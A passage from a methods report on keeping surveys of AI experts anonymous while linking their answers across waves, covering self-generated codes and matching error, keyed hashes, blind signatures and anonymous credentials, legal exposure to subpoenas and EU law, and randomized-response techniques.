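Evidence on adults is thinner. Wilson, Hoge and colleagues (2010), in *Application of a new method for linking anonymous survey data*, surveyed US soldiers three, six and twelve months after they returned from Iraq, and linked the surveys using four self-generated elements plus demographic facts. The linked records agreed closely on facts not used for linking, a good sign that the matches were correct. Yurek, Vasey and Havens (2008), in *The Use of Self-Generated Identification Codes in Longitudinal Research*, used such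 codes with hospital nurses. Nobody seems to have tested them on AI researchers. A review by Audette, Hammond and Rochester (2019), *Methodological Issues With Coding Participants in Anonymous Psychological Longitudinal Studies*, found no consensus on which method of anonymous matching works best.

AI researchers should make fewer slips than 13-year-olds, and an online form can offer menus, which prevent some errors, such as when several of the Hamburg students wrote letters from their birth month instead of the day. But the field is international, and a researcher whose mother's name has two common spellings in the Latin alphabet may not remember which one she used last year. Most of the school studies also had the advantage of searching for each student's match only within one school or class, often a few dozen people. A study of experts would have to search the whole panel unless it divided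 people by employer, and people change employers.

It seems reasonable to guess that the codes will match 75% to 90% of returning experts in a yearly survey, but a pilot would give a better estimate.

### Choosing the length of a code

Ruth's four answers were a month, a number of siblings and two initials. There are 12 possible months and, say, 4 possible sibling counts. Some initials are more common than others, so this estimate uses 15 equally likely letters instead of 26. That gives 12 × 15 × 4 × 15 = 10,800 possible codes. In a panel of 300, the chance that someone else has exactly Ruth's code is about 299/10,800, or 3%.

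Now suppose each element has a 5% chance of coming out differently the second time. Then

P(same code) = 0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

P(at most one difference) = 0.95⁴ + 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 99%

The formula assumes that errors in different elements are independent, and the Ontario data support this. Multiplying the five elements' separate consistency rates predicts that 65% of students would repeat the whole code, and 65% did. The 5% error rate is less well supported. Errors averaged 8% per element in Ontario, and Kearney and colleagues' 46% exact match rate after a year implies about 10% for each of their seven elements, or somewhat less if some students were absent.

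Allowing one difference between codes links nearly everyone, but it also produces false matches. Eleven codes differ from Ruth's only in the month, 14 only in her mother's initial, 3 only in siblings and 14 only in birthplace. Including her own, that makes 43 acceptable codes instead of one, so on average 299 × 43/10,800 ≈ 1.2 of the other 299 panelists would wrongly match her.

Organizers can avoid most of the damage by linking exact matches first and removing them from the pool. Suppose 300 people answer each year, and 60 of those in the second year are newcomers replacing people who left. After the organizers discard duplicate codes, exact matching yields about 188 correct links and one wrong one. They then link remaining codes that differ in one element, but only where neither code has another candidate. This adds about 18 correct links and 7 wrong ones. Allowing one mismatch therefore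 recovers fewer than half of the 41 people who made a single mistake, and more than a quarter of the links it adds are false.

A longer code helps far more. The next table adds elements with 15 equally likely values each, again with a 5% error rate.

| Elements | Possible codes | Same code twice | At most one difference | Wrong candidates per person, allowing one difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
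| 4 | 10,800 | 81% | 99% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 162,000 | 77% | 98% | 0.1 |
| 6 | 2,430,000 | 74% | 97% | 0.01 |

With six elements, the same procedure correctly links about 232 of the 240 returning panelists and probably makes no wrong links. If each element fails 10% of the time instead of 5%, it still links about 213. Simulations in *Die Anwendung statistischer Record-Linkage-Methoden auf selbst-generierte Codes bei Längsschnitterhebungen* (Schnell and colleagues, 2006), a German article on automated linkage, also favored much longer codes than usual, combined with software that tolerates errors. The German school panel got worse results from its longer code because two elements were bad and the comparison allowed no errors.

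Real answers are less evenly spread than assumed in these tables. If 45% of experts have no older siblings, 33% have one, 14% have two and 8% have more than two, two random experts give the same answer 34% of the time. The question then separates people about as well as one with three equally likely answers, although it has four. An organizer can correct for this by estimating how often two random people would give the same answer for each element of the code.

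### How linkage errors distort the results

When a false match joins two people's answers, the difference between them looks like one person's change of mind. In the earlier example, nine experts gave estimates ranging from 1% to 50%. If none of them changed their estimate but the researchers mistakenly linked two of the nine at random, the apparent change would average 18 percentage points.

Wrong links hardly affect the average change. Even if all 8 wrong links among 214 joined a leaver who said 10% to a newcomer who said 20%, they would raise it by only about 0.4 points. They have a much larger effect on the number of big changes. Suppose 5% of the 206 correctly linked panelists, or about 10 people, really moved by more than ten points. About 5 of the 8 wrong links would also show a move that large, so a third of the apparent big changes would be false. Any analysis of what those panelists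 had in common would then be based partly on noise. The error would matter most to a journalist who wanted to know how many experts had become alarmed over the year.

Organizers can look for false matches without knowing who anyone is. *Using Self-Generated Identification Codes to Match Questionnaires in Panel Studies* (Grube, Morgan and Kearney) matched Irish school students' questionnaires a month apart and compared how consistently the linked pairs answered questions whose answers should be stable. For smoking, the correlation between waves was 0.81 among pairs with identical codes and 0.78 among pairs whose codes had one difference. If many of the latter had joined two different students, their correlation would have been much lower. An AI panel could do the same with a dull question whose answer rarely changes, such as the respondent's usual programming language, as long as it's not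 part of the code.

Missed matches are more common than false ones in nearly every study. If they occur at random, they only reduce precision. They can bias the results when the people who fail to match hold different opinions, and there is a fair amount of evidence that they often do. In the Irish study, 18% of exactly matched students had tried drugs, compared with 29% of unmatched ones, though some of the unmatched students may have been absent rather than careless. In Hong Kong, the matched students had more positive attitudes to the sexual health program that the survey was evaluating. In Duisburg, women made up 54% of respondents in 2019 but 62% of those linked to the panel, and almost half of the parents had dropped out of the linked data.

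Linking does not always produce a biased sample. The linked soldiers showed no notable bias, and Kearney and colleagues found their linked students representative on a wide range of measures. The Irish bias was smaller when all students were counted together, with 19% of matched students having tried drugs compared with 22% of the full sample. The Duisburg team later compared each wave with more of the earlier ones and filled 3,589 gaps. This cut the unlinked share of the 2019 respondents from 38% to 15%, and the main findings on crime barely changed.

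Still, respondents can spoil a code on purpose, which is a particular concern for an AI panel. Direnga and colleagues thought some of their students had deliberately given false student numbers. An expert who fears her employer might give a different false name for her mother each year so that her answers can't be linked.

Suppose 240 experts answer in both years and nobody leaves or joins. Sixty of them, all company staff, raise their estimates by ten points, and the other 180 don't change theirs. The true average change is 2.5 points. If the code links only half of the company staff but 90% of the others, the linked data contain 30 people who raised their estimates and 162 who didn't, and the average change is 1.6 points. Each missed match looks like one expert leaving and another joining, so an analyst would attribute the other 0.9 points to turnover, which linkage was supposed to separate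 from changes of opinion.

As an easy safeguard, Lipp and colleagues recommend asking everyone whether they took part last year. Respondents who say yes but have no match are probably missed matches, and the organizers can compare their answers with those of the linked respondents. In the German school panel, these unmatched respondents made up 9% to 12% of participants. If they are mostly lab staff, or mostly people with high estimates, the organizers know that the measured change is biased and roughly in which direction.

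### What colleagues can look up

Respondents tend to trust these codes. In an earlier study that Direnga and colleagues cite, they rated how difficult the code was to "break" at 4.85 on a scale from 0 to 5. AI safety researchers, many of whom think about security professionally, might give it a lower and more accurate score.

Only one party holds the key that links a conventional pseudonym to a person, but anyone who knows the right facts about Ruth can link her to a self-generated code. That includes her friends, her former housemates and anyone who has read an interview in which she talks about growing up in Leeds. If a snooper obtains the file for a panel of 300 and knows Ruth's birthplace and how many older siblings she has, about five other panelists will also match. If the snooper also finds her mother's first name, there is a 72% chance that Ruth will be the only match.

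The code identifies people even more easily when it is combined with facts about their jobs. In a panel of 339 with 60 job categories, Ruth shares her category with five or six others on average. Adding just the first letter of her birthplace would single her out about 69% of the time. Organizers should therefore treat the code as an identifying detail, never release it, and replace it with a random number once they have linked the waves. At Bond University in Australia, a statistician replaces the students' codes with new ones before the research team sees any data, according to *Reflections on the Development and Implementation of a University Student Health Survey*.

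Codes can still be long, because the risk to anonymity depends on how many of the elements a snooper can find out. A four-element code already gives 97% of a 300-person panel a unique combination, so a fifth and sixth element do little harm if they are private. Agley and colleagues built a whole code without names or birthdays, using elements such as the first pet's name, backpack color and the last two digits of a locker combination, and matched 79% of the possible pairs after about two weeks. Backpacks and lockers won't work for adults surveyed a year apart. Adults have more first events to draw on, though professional profiles list the first job. Some respondents will also notice that their bank uses the first pet's name as a security question.

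Respondents can also invent part of the code. In *Academic stress and employment anxiety among graduating students*, students combined two letters of a memorable word with a two-digit number of their choice and their birth month. No colleague could look up the word or the number. But a respondent may well forget both by the next year, and with no way to recover the code, their answers from the two waves can't be linked.

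A code also doesn't protect respondents if the survey software records a more revealing identifier. *Australian podiatry workforce* describes a survey of a single profession in which participants made their own codes so that the researchers would not know who they were. Where the linking details were incomplete, the researchers looked at internet addresses as a last resort. They may have had no interest in identifying anyone, but in a similar survey, an AI lab employee who answered from the office would send her employer's internet address along with her code. Organizers who promise anonymity have to turn off address logging before the first wave and accept that some records will stay unlinked.

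Self-generated codes would be a poor choice for a panel like LEAP. To award its accuracy prizes, LEAP must link old forecasts to the people it pays, and a code issued to each member would do this with far fewer errors. Monthly waves would also give respondents many more chances to enter a self-generated code incorrectly.

The codes make more sense for an unpaid survey with two or three waves, where the question is so sensitive that experts wouldn't trust anyone with a list of names, and the main result is an average rather than a count of people who changed their minds. Each code needs about six elements, most of them absent from public biographies, and the survey needs to ask whether respondents took part in the previous wave. Before launch, the organizers could ask a few pairs of colleagues to fill in each other's codes. If the colleagues get more than one or two elements right, the organizers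 should change the elements or link the waves some other way.

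## Linking waves with keys, third parties and anonymous tokens

The other ways of linking waves rely on an identifier that somebody issues to Ruth or that she already has, such as her email address. They produce fewer errors, but Ruth has to trust the people who handle the identifier. The designs differ mainly in how much trust they require.

### A list of names

The simplest design requires the most trust in the research team. The team keeps a list of names, email addresses and codes, and stores the answers under the codes in a separate file. Beckord calls matching on plain names probably the simplest and safest way to link data. The team can pay respondents, remind them, and update their addresses when they change jobs, so it should link nearly everyone who returns. Keeping two files protects respondents against a thief who gets only one, but not against the team itself.

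An outside key holder, such as a university statistics office, can take over the list:

1. The key holder gives each invitee a random code and emails her a personal survey link that contains it.
2. Ruth answers on the team's survey page, and the team stores her answers under the code.
3. Once a week, the team sends the key holder the codes of everyone who has finished. The key holder pays those people and reminds the rest.
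4. In the next wave, the key holder sends out the same codes again.

The key holder must never see the answers, including any that the team publishes. If the team released individual rows with their codes, the key holder could use Ruth's code to find her answers, so the team should replace the codes with fresh random numbers before releasing the data. The team could also identify one person's answers by asking the key holder to send that person a special questionnaire. A key holder can prevent this by refusing to send any survey to fewer than, say, 50 people.

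### Hashing email addresses

Some organizers hash email addresses to try to avoid keeping any list. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can run the function backwards. If the team stored only the hash of Ruth's address, it would recognize her next year from a file that contains no addresses.

Someone with a list of the field's 3,000 email addresses can identify respondents without reversing the hash function, by hashing every address and checking which results appear in the file. An ordinary laptop can compute a million hashes per second, so this takes three thousandths of a second. Such a list isn't hard to compile, since LEAP's team found its experts mostly through public sources and many company addresses follow a pattern. The research team already has a list because it sent the invitations.

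The deliberately slow hash functions that websites use to protect passwords also fail in a field this small, because trying 3,000 addresses at one second per guess takes 50 minutes. Adding the same random text to every address before hashing doesn't help either if the text is in the stolen file.

A keyed hash fixes the problem by mixing each address with a long, secret random number. A snooper who doesn't know the number can't compute hashes to compare with the file. A standard key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so guessing it is hopeless.

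The holder of the key can still hash all 3,000 addresses and identify everyone if they get the answers. An outside body should therefore hold the key and run the page where Ruth types her address. That page computes the hash and sends her to the survey with it. A key is easier to guard and destroy than a name list, and once every copy is destroyed, nobody can match addresses to answers by hashing them again. Two bodies can also share the job. The second hashes the first one's output under its own key, so identifying anyone requires both bodies.

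Keyed hashes are fragile in practice because changing one character of the input produces a completely different string. Software can ignore differences in capitalization, but if Ruth enters her work email address in one wave and changes employers before the next, the team can't link her responses. People who move between a lab and a nonprofit are among the most interesting in the panel, so the survey should ask for a personal email address.

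Error-tolerant encodings such as Bloom filters address the spelling problem. In 2009, Rainer Schnell and two colleagues proposed using them to link records. The method splits a name into overlapping pairs of letters and uses keyed hashes to decide which positions in a long string of zeros each pair changes to ones. Similar names get similar strings. "Catherine" and "Katherine" each have eight letter pairs and share seven, so their similarity on the usual scale is 2 × 7/(8 + 8) = 0.88.

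This helps when two organizations have lists that spell the same people's names differently and can't ask those people again. But attackers also exploit similarity. Common names produce common patterns, and in 2011 Mehmet Kuzu and colleagues used name frequencies to decode some of them without the key. Later attacks compare the similarities among strips with the similarities among names on a known list, and the field's 3,000 names would make a convenient list. If a survey's organizers can ask Ruth for her address or code again, they have little reason to take this risk.

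### Blind signatures

All of these designs let somebody work out which code is Ruth's. In 1982, the cryptographer David Chaum described a way to vouch for a person without learning which identifier she will use.

In a paper version, Ruth writes a random number on a slip and seals it in an envelope lined with carbon paper. A registrar checks who she is and signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip. Ruth later sends in the slip with her answers. The signature shows the team that an eligible person sent them, but the registrar never saw the number.

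The digital version, called a blind signature, uses multiplication instead of an envelope. The registrar publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by n. The three numbers are related so that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e gives back the original. Here is an example with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7:

1. Ruth's computer picks a token, 5, and a blinding number, 2. It sends the registrar 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
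2. The registrar checks that Ruth is eligible and hasn't had a signature before, and returns 7⁷, which leaves 28.
3. Her computer divides by the blinding number and gets 14, which is the registrar's signature on 5.
4. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ leaves 5.

The registrar saw only 7 and 28, and the survey team sees only 5 and 14. Almost any token could have produced the 7 with a suitable blinding number, so they can't match the two pairs by comparing records. In practice, n has more than 600 digits, and the software hashes the token first to prevent forgeries.

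For a panel, the signed token can be the pseudonym. Ruth sends the same token in every wave, and the team accepts it once per wave. Since the registrar signs only one token per person, nobody can answer twice in the same wave. But anyone who saw the team's file could copy Ruth's token and answer in her name. To prevent this, the token should be a public key, and her device should sign each new set of answers with the matching private key.

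### Anonymous credentials and ANONIZE

An anonymous credential goes further. It is a signed statement that Ruth can prove she holds without showing it to anyone. In 2014, Hohenberger, Myers and colleagues, in *ANONIZE*, built a survey system on this idea. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. The system works in four steps:

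1. **Registration.** Ruth's computer picks a secret number s. It sends the registrar her email address and a sealed version of s, which commits her to the number without revealing it. The registrar checks that the address is hers and hasn't registered before, then signs both. The signature is her credential.
2. **Eligibility.** The organizers choose an identifier v for the survey and publish a signed list of the email addresses that may answer it.
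3. **Answering.** Ruth's computer calculates a token t = F(s, v), where F is a function whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know s. It sends t and her answers. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the registrar signed her credential, that the same address is on the list, and that she calculated t correctly.
4. **Checking.** The organizers verify the proof and compare t with the tokens they already have. Ruth always gets the same t in the same survey, so a second entry is obvious, and they can keep only the latest.

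The registrar and the organizers can't work out who holds a given token, even if they pool everything they know. Ruth can also see who else is on the public list, so she would notice a survey aimed at her alone. The drawback is that colleagues can see who was invited. Organizers should list everyone they invited, which may be thousands of people, not just the few hundred who enrolled.

ANONIZE deliberately gives Ruth a different token in each survey, which prevents the linkage that a panel needs. The obvious change is to use the same v in every wave. In *CAnonize*, a faster redesign of the system, Lonfils, Pereira and colleagues (2026) consider what happens if someone answers twice under one identifier. In their system and in the version of ANONIZE that Hohenberger and colleagues implemented, this reveals that one person sent both answers, but not who.

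However, the formal guarantee covers only one answer per identifier, and in ANONIZE's more general blueprint a second answer could expose the sender. A cryptographer should therefore check any panel version before it goes live. The software would also need changes, because ANONIZE instructs a user's program not to answer the same survey twice and replaces old answers that carry the same token. But organizers could decide how long a pseudonym lasts. If they changed v every two years, nobody could build up the long sequences of estimates that make a panelist recognizable.

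Computing time is not an obstacle for a panel of this size. On a 2009 desktop computer, Hohenberger and colleagues checked one ANONIZE answer in 0.12 seconds with their faster settings, so 339 answers would take about 41 seconds. The Brave web browser used ANONIZE and later dropped it, partly because of its computing demands, but Brave has millions of users.

The larger problem is software. CAnonize is a prototype, and an organizer would have to pay someone to turn it into a product that an economist can use without help. Respondents would also have to trust that product. If it runs on the organizers' web page, the organizers could send Ruth an altered version that quietly reports her secret number to them. To rule this out, she needs a separate program whose code outsiders have checked.

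### Lost tokens, network traces, timing and payment

If Ruth loses her credential, nobody can look it up, because nobody else knows her secret number. The registrar can issue a new one, but then she has a new pseudonym, and her old answers can't be linked to her new ones. Her old credential also still works, so someone who only pretended to lose theirs could answer twice. The registrar can count the requests, however. If 15 of 300 panelists ask for replacements, there can be at most 15 double entries, and the other 95% remain linkable, which is better than self-generated codes are likely to achieve. Panelists can store a backup in a password manager, provided it isn't their employer's.

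Cryptography doesn't hide the internet address an answer comes from. Hohenberger and colleagues suggest sending answers to ordinary surveys through a relay service, and answers to highly sensitive ones through Tor, which passes traffic through several computers so that none of them knows both the sender and the destination. Neither protects Ruth if she answers on a company laptop that records her screen, and connecting to Tor from inside an AI lab might itself attract attention.

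Timing can also identify respondents. Hohenberger and colleagues describe a course evaluation system at the University of Virginia that leaked the order in which students took part, which anyone could compare with the order of the published comments. In a panel, if the registrar signs Ruth's token at 2:14 and an answer arrives at 2:31, someone who sees both times could link the answer to her without breaking the cryptography. Everyone should register before the wave opens, so that any registered person could have sent any of the answers. The team should then store the answers in shuffled order, without timestamps.

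Payment can stay separate from the answers. In the Duisburg panel, respondents claimed their €25 on an address card filled out separately. An online panel could use a second blind signature. When the survey accepts Ruth's answers, it blindly signs a receipt, which she sends to a payment office a few weeks later with her bank details. The office learns that she took part, but not which answers are hers.

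Accuracy prizes reveal more. If Ruth is one of three winners, anyone who sees both the payments and the answers knows that her row is one of the three most accurate. Charity donations, like those in the experiment on psychologists, would avoid this.

### Checking employment in an anonymous survey

Tokens work best when organizers start with a list of eligible people. Without one, they need another way to check that respondents are who they claim to be. AIWI faced this problem in its 2026 survey because anyone can open the questionnaire from its website. The survey asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about safety concerns and barriers to raising them.

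AIWI promises "No IP tracking, no cookies, no metadata collection" and lets respondents leave their employer's name blank. But on the same page, it lists its methods for confirming that respondents work at these companies, including "We monitor metadata on survey completion and inconsistent navigation patterns."

The two statements are consistent if the first refers only to data that could identify a device. The time someone spends on each page probably wouldn't reveal who they are. But a security-minded respondent who notices the second statement will wonder what else the first one leaves out. AIWI could solve this by replacing "no metadata" with a list of exactly what it records and when it deletes each item.

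There is good reason to check that respondents are employees. Suppose 100 real employees respond and 30 of them say they have kept a safety concern to themselves. If 20 outsiders pose as employees and all say the same, the result rises from 30% to 50/120, or 42%.

AIWI's other checks also carry risks. It asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, but the more specific a question is to one company, the more surely a correct answer reveals an employer the respondent chose not to name. It also uses "verified entry points" based on how it recruited people, and these identify a respondent if their link was sent to no one else. A link shared by hundreds of employees reveals little.

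With a blind signature, a registrar could check Ruth's company badge on a video call and sign her token without ever seeing her answers, so there would be no need to monitor her behavior during the survey. But Ruth would have to give her name to a whistleblower organization, or to someone working with it, before answering any questions. Even taking part in a survey on this topic could cause her trouble, and many employees would probably refuse. AIWI may be right to accept a few impostors in return for more genuine respondents. The case for a registrar is stronger for a panel on AI forecasts, where taking part is less incriminating.

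### Courts and subpoenas

A court may be able to force a key holder to reveal identities that are hidden from the research team. The standard cautionary example is Boston College's Belfast Project. Between 2001 and 2006, it interviewed former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland and promised to keep each recording closed until the interviewee died or agreed to its release. The project filed the interviews under codes, and only a librarian and the project's director were supposed to have access to the key.

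In 2011, US prosecutors acting on a British request subpoenaed Boston College for interviews about the 1972 murder of Jean McConville. The college fought part of the demand, and in 2013 an appeals court cut the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11. Prosecutors in Belfast later charged Ivor Bell, claiming he was the interviewee filed as "Z". A judge ruled the recordings inadmissible in 2019 and Bell was cleared, more than five years after his arrest.

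The codes gave little protection because the same court could demand both the key and the interviews. Moving the key abroad might not have helped, since the request itself came from another country under a treaty. The project's director had signed a contract that promised confidentiality only "to the extent American law allows", but the form that interviewees signed left out this limit. Organizers should state any such limit in the invitation.

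A company in a lawsuit might care that Ruth's estimate is 20%, though few prosecutors will. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, one of the nonprofits, said the subpoena demanded his private messages with former OpenAI employees, among others. None of this concerned a survey, but a similar request could cover candid comments from lab staff held by a survey institute, and a small institute may struggle to pay lawyers to resist.

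In the United States, a Certificate of Confidentiality bars researchers from disclosing identifiable, sensitive information in legal proceedings without the participant's consent. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) automatically covers the research it funds. Other researchers can apply, but they have to show that their project is health-related, which would be hard for a panel on AI forecasts. Applying may still be worthwhile, since a certificate would protect Ruth far better than a promise. Without a certificate, organizers can set a date for destroying the key and keep to it, but once they receive a subpoena it is usually too late to delete anything.

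### Coded answers under EU law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers personal data but not anonymous data, so European organizers need to know whether a coded answer counts as personal data. In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a similar question in EDPS v SRB (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors. The agency passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, with codes instead of names, without having told the commenters that it would.

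The court found that opinions are closely linked to the person who holds them, so Ruth's 20% relates to her. It also found that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone, because a recipient may be unable to identify the people behind the codes. Finally, it found that the duty to disclose who will receive the data depends on whether the collector, not the recipient, can identify those people. A team that can look Ruth up must therefore tell her at the start about any outside analysts, even if they will see only coded data.

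European privacy regulators have since drafted guidance that makes independence important. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a contractor who processes data on a client's behalf is in the same legal position as the client, while an independent institute that receives coded hospital records and decides for itself how to use them is judged by what it can find out. The draft also counts ways of identifying people available only through a third party. A key holder that has to obey the research team therefore seems to provide little legal separation, because the team could order it to hand over the names. The contract should give the key holder the right and the duty to refuse.

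Even then, a linked panel may count as personal data. One of the draft's three tests, "No Record Isolation", is whether anyone can isolate a person's record, and the purpose of linkage is to keep each person's record distinct. Failing the test requires a closer look at whether someone could single Ruth out, but doesn't by itself make the panel personal data.

The rules may also change. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). In the same month, EU governments agreed on a position for revising the GDPR. They want to keep its definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymization (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Until the rules are settled, it is safer to treat linked answers as personal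 data.

### Choosing a design

For a paid panel like LEAP, an independent key holder with random codes and a fixed deletion date is probably the best compromise. It needs no special software, and reminders and prizes still work. Tokens are worth the extra work when respondents wouldn't trust anyone with a list, or when a subpoena is a serious possibility. None of these designs prevents someone from recognizing Ruth by the content of her answers. The costs in the table are rough judgments.

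| Design | Who can tell which answers are Ruth's | What can fail | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name list held by the team | The team, a thief who gets both files, a court | A leak, a curious colleague, a subpoena | Almost nothing |
| Name list held by an outside key holder | The team and key holder together, or a court that can reach both | Collusion, a key holder who has to obey the team | A contract and some work in each wave |
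| Hash without a key | Anyone with the file and a list of addresses | Fails immediately in a small field | Almost nothing, but not worth using |
| Keyed hash, with the key held outside | Anyone with both the file and the key | A stolen key, changed email addresses | A contract and a simple web page |
| Bloom filter | Anyone with the file and the key, and sometimes without the key | Attacks based on name patterns, false matches | Specialist software and advice |
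| Blind signature or anonymous credential | Nobody, unless timing, internet addresses or altered software give her away | Lost tokens, faulty software, respondents who give up | Custom software, an outside security review and a help desk |

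## Disguising single answers with randomized response

Even if nobody can look up Ruth's pseudonym, a colleague may recognize her row from her job or her comments and then read her answer. Randomized response protects the answer because chance may alter it before Ruth sends it. Someone who knows that the row is hers still can't be sure what she believes. Neither can the researchers, but they can estimate how many people in the group hold a given view.

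### Warner's method

The idea comes from Stanley Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965). Suppose the organizers want to know how many experts would say yes to "Do you put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%?" Instead of asking directly, they give each expert a spinner that points to one of two statements:

- "I put the chance above 10%", with probability 75%.
- "I put the chance at 10% or below", with probability 25%.

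Ruth spins in private and answers only "yes" or "no", depending on whether the statement she lands on is true of her. Her estimate is 20%, so she would answer "yes" to the first statement and "no" to the second. A colleague whose estimate is 2% would give the opposite answers, so a "yes" could come from either of them.

Let π be the true share of experts above 10%, and p the probability that the spinner points to the first statement. The expected share of "yes" replies is

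λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

The organizers observe a share λ̂ of "yes" replies and solve for π:

π̂ = (λ̂ + p − 1)/(2p − 1)

If 30 of 100 experts are above 10%, about 22.5 of them will say yes, along with about 17.5 of the other 70. That makes 40, and the formula gives (0.40 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 30%. If p were 50%, the formula would divide by zero, because everyone would be equally likely to say yes and the replies would contain no information.

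The price is precision. An observed share has variance λ(1 − λ)/n, and dividing by 2p − 1 increases this to

Var(π̂) = λ(1 − λ)/(n(2p − 1)²)

Substituting the expression for λ and multiplying out gives λ(1 − λ) = π(1 − π)(2p − 1)² + p(1 − p), so

Var(π̂) = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

The first term is the variance from asking the question directly, and the second is the variance the spinner adds. With 100 experts, p = 0.75 and a true share of 30%, the terms are 0.0021 and 0.0075. The standard error rises from 4.6 to 9.8 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error from about 9 points to 19. Since 0.0021/0.0096 is 0.22, the 100 disguised answers give an estimate as precise as about 22 direct ones would.

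Organizers can choose a different p, but more privacy means less precision. The last column shows the probability that someone who says "yes" really is above 10%, if 30% of the panel are.

| p | Standard error, 100 experts | Equivalent direct answers | Chance that a "yes" comes from someone above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24.9 points | 3 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 9.8 points | 22 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 5.9 points | 60 | 79% |

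### How much shading would justify the cost

A direct question gives a more precise estimate than randomized response, but the estimate is biased if people aren't fully truthful. Warner compared the two methods by their mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. As more people answer, the noise from the spinner shrinks but the bias stays the same, so randomized response is more likely to have the smaller error in a large survey.

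The next table shows how many of the experts above 10% would have to deny it when asked directly for the disguised question to be more accurate. It uses p = 0.75 and a true share of 30%, and assumes that everyone answers the disguised question honestly.

| Respondents | Standard error, direct | Standard error, disguised | Denials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (top-lab staff on LEAP) | 8.8 points | 18.9 points | 59% |
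| 100 | 4.6 points | 9.8 points | 30% |
| 339 (all LEAP experts) | 2.5 points | 5.3 points | 16% |
| 2,778 (AI Impacts, 2023) | 0.9 points | 1.9 points | 5.5% |

Nobody knows how many AI experts would deny holding a high estimate. Lab employees have the most to fear, but their group is too small for randomized response. With 27 lab employees, chance alone would make the estimated share negative about 4% of the time. The noise would be much less of a problem in a survey of thousands of authors.

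### Other ways to disguise an answer

Later methods try to make the task easier or less odd. Ruth's mother, as before, was born in March.

| Method | What Ruth does | What her reply hides |
|---|---|---|
| Forced response | Tosses two coins. Two heads mean "say yes", two tails mean "say no", and anything else means "answer truthfully" | Whether the coins dictated her reply |
| Unrelated question | Tosses a coin to decide whether to answer the risk question or "Was your mother born in an even-numbered month?" | Which question she answered |
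| Crosswise | Reads the risk question together with "Was your mother born in January, February or March?", and says only whether her two answers are the same | Both answers, unless someone knows the birthday |
| List | Counts how many statements on a list are true of her. A random half of the panel get a list that includes the risk statement | Which statements she counted |
| Added noise | Adds a random number to her estimate and reports the total | Her exact estimate |

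The first three are variants of Warner's method. In the versions above, someone above 10% gives the more incriminating reply 75% of the time and anyone else gives it 25% of the time, so the standard error is again 9.8 points. In the crosswise version, the more incriminating reply is "different", because three-quarters of people have a mother born later in the year.

Small changes in the design can affect whom it protects. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form of forced response in which heads means "answer truthfully" and tails means "say yes". Respondents whose estimate is above 10% can never say no in this version, so a "no" proves that the respondent's estimate is 10% or below. That is harmless when only a high estimate is embarrassing, but at a company where a low estimate looks naive, it would expose the people who needed the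 disguise.

The crosswise method needs no coin, which is convenient online, but it relies on a fact about the respondent that other people may know. If the same survey links its waves with a self-generated code that starts with the mother's birth month, as Ruth's does, the researchers can read her answer to the innocent question from the code and undo the disguise. They therefore have to choose a fact that appears in neither the code nor a biography.

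The list method is the easiest to explain. If experts count an average of 1.5 true statements on the short list and 1.8 on the list that adds the risk statement, about 30% of the panel hold the view. Different people have to answer each list, though, and variation in the innocent statements also adds noise. With 100 experts and three innocent statements, each true of half the panel independently of the others, the standard error is about 18 percentage points. A double list gives everyone two lists and puts the sensitive statement on one of them at random, which reduces the standard error to about 13 points. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used double lists to ask online survey participants whether they had used AI tools to help complete a study. They assigned 1,996 people to the lists and only 504 to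 the direct question.

Lists also fail to hide answers at the extremes. If all three innocent statements are true of Ruth, she must report four out of four, which reveals her view. This would happen to one in eight of the people above 10%. Researchers usually avoid this by choosing innocent statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

Adding a little noise to a risk estimate hides very little. If Ruth adds a random number between −10 and 10 and reports 27%, anyone can work out that her estimate is at least 17%. Noise also cancels out of a mean but not a median. In the earlier example of nine experts, whose median was 10% and mean 15.3%, heavy noise would pull the median of the reported numbers toward the mean. Warner suggested dividing quantities into classes and asking a separate disguised question about each class. An organizer could do this with ranges such as "1% to 5%", but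 each extra question reveals a little more about each expert's estimate.

### Tests against known answers

All these formulas assume that people follow the instructions. The most cited evidence that the methods work is *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004), which reviews 38 studies. In six of them, researchers knew from records that respondents had, for example, been arrested or failed a course. On average, 38% of answers in these six studies were false denials with randomized response, compared with 49% with other methods. The other 32 studies had no such records, but randomized response produced the more plausible result for about three-quarters of their 226 questions, and its advantage was larger for more sensitive topics.

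Randomized response did worse than a face-to-face interview in two of the five record-based studies that compared methods. In the other 32 studies, its advantage was smaller over questionnaires that people fill in alone, which is how an AI panel would ask. The record-based studies could detect only false denials, because everyone whose answers they checked had the trait in question.

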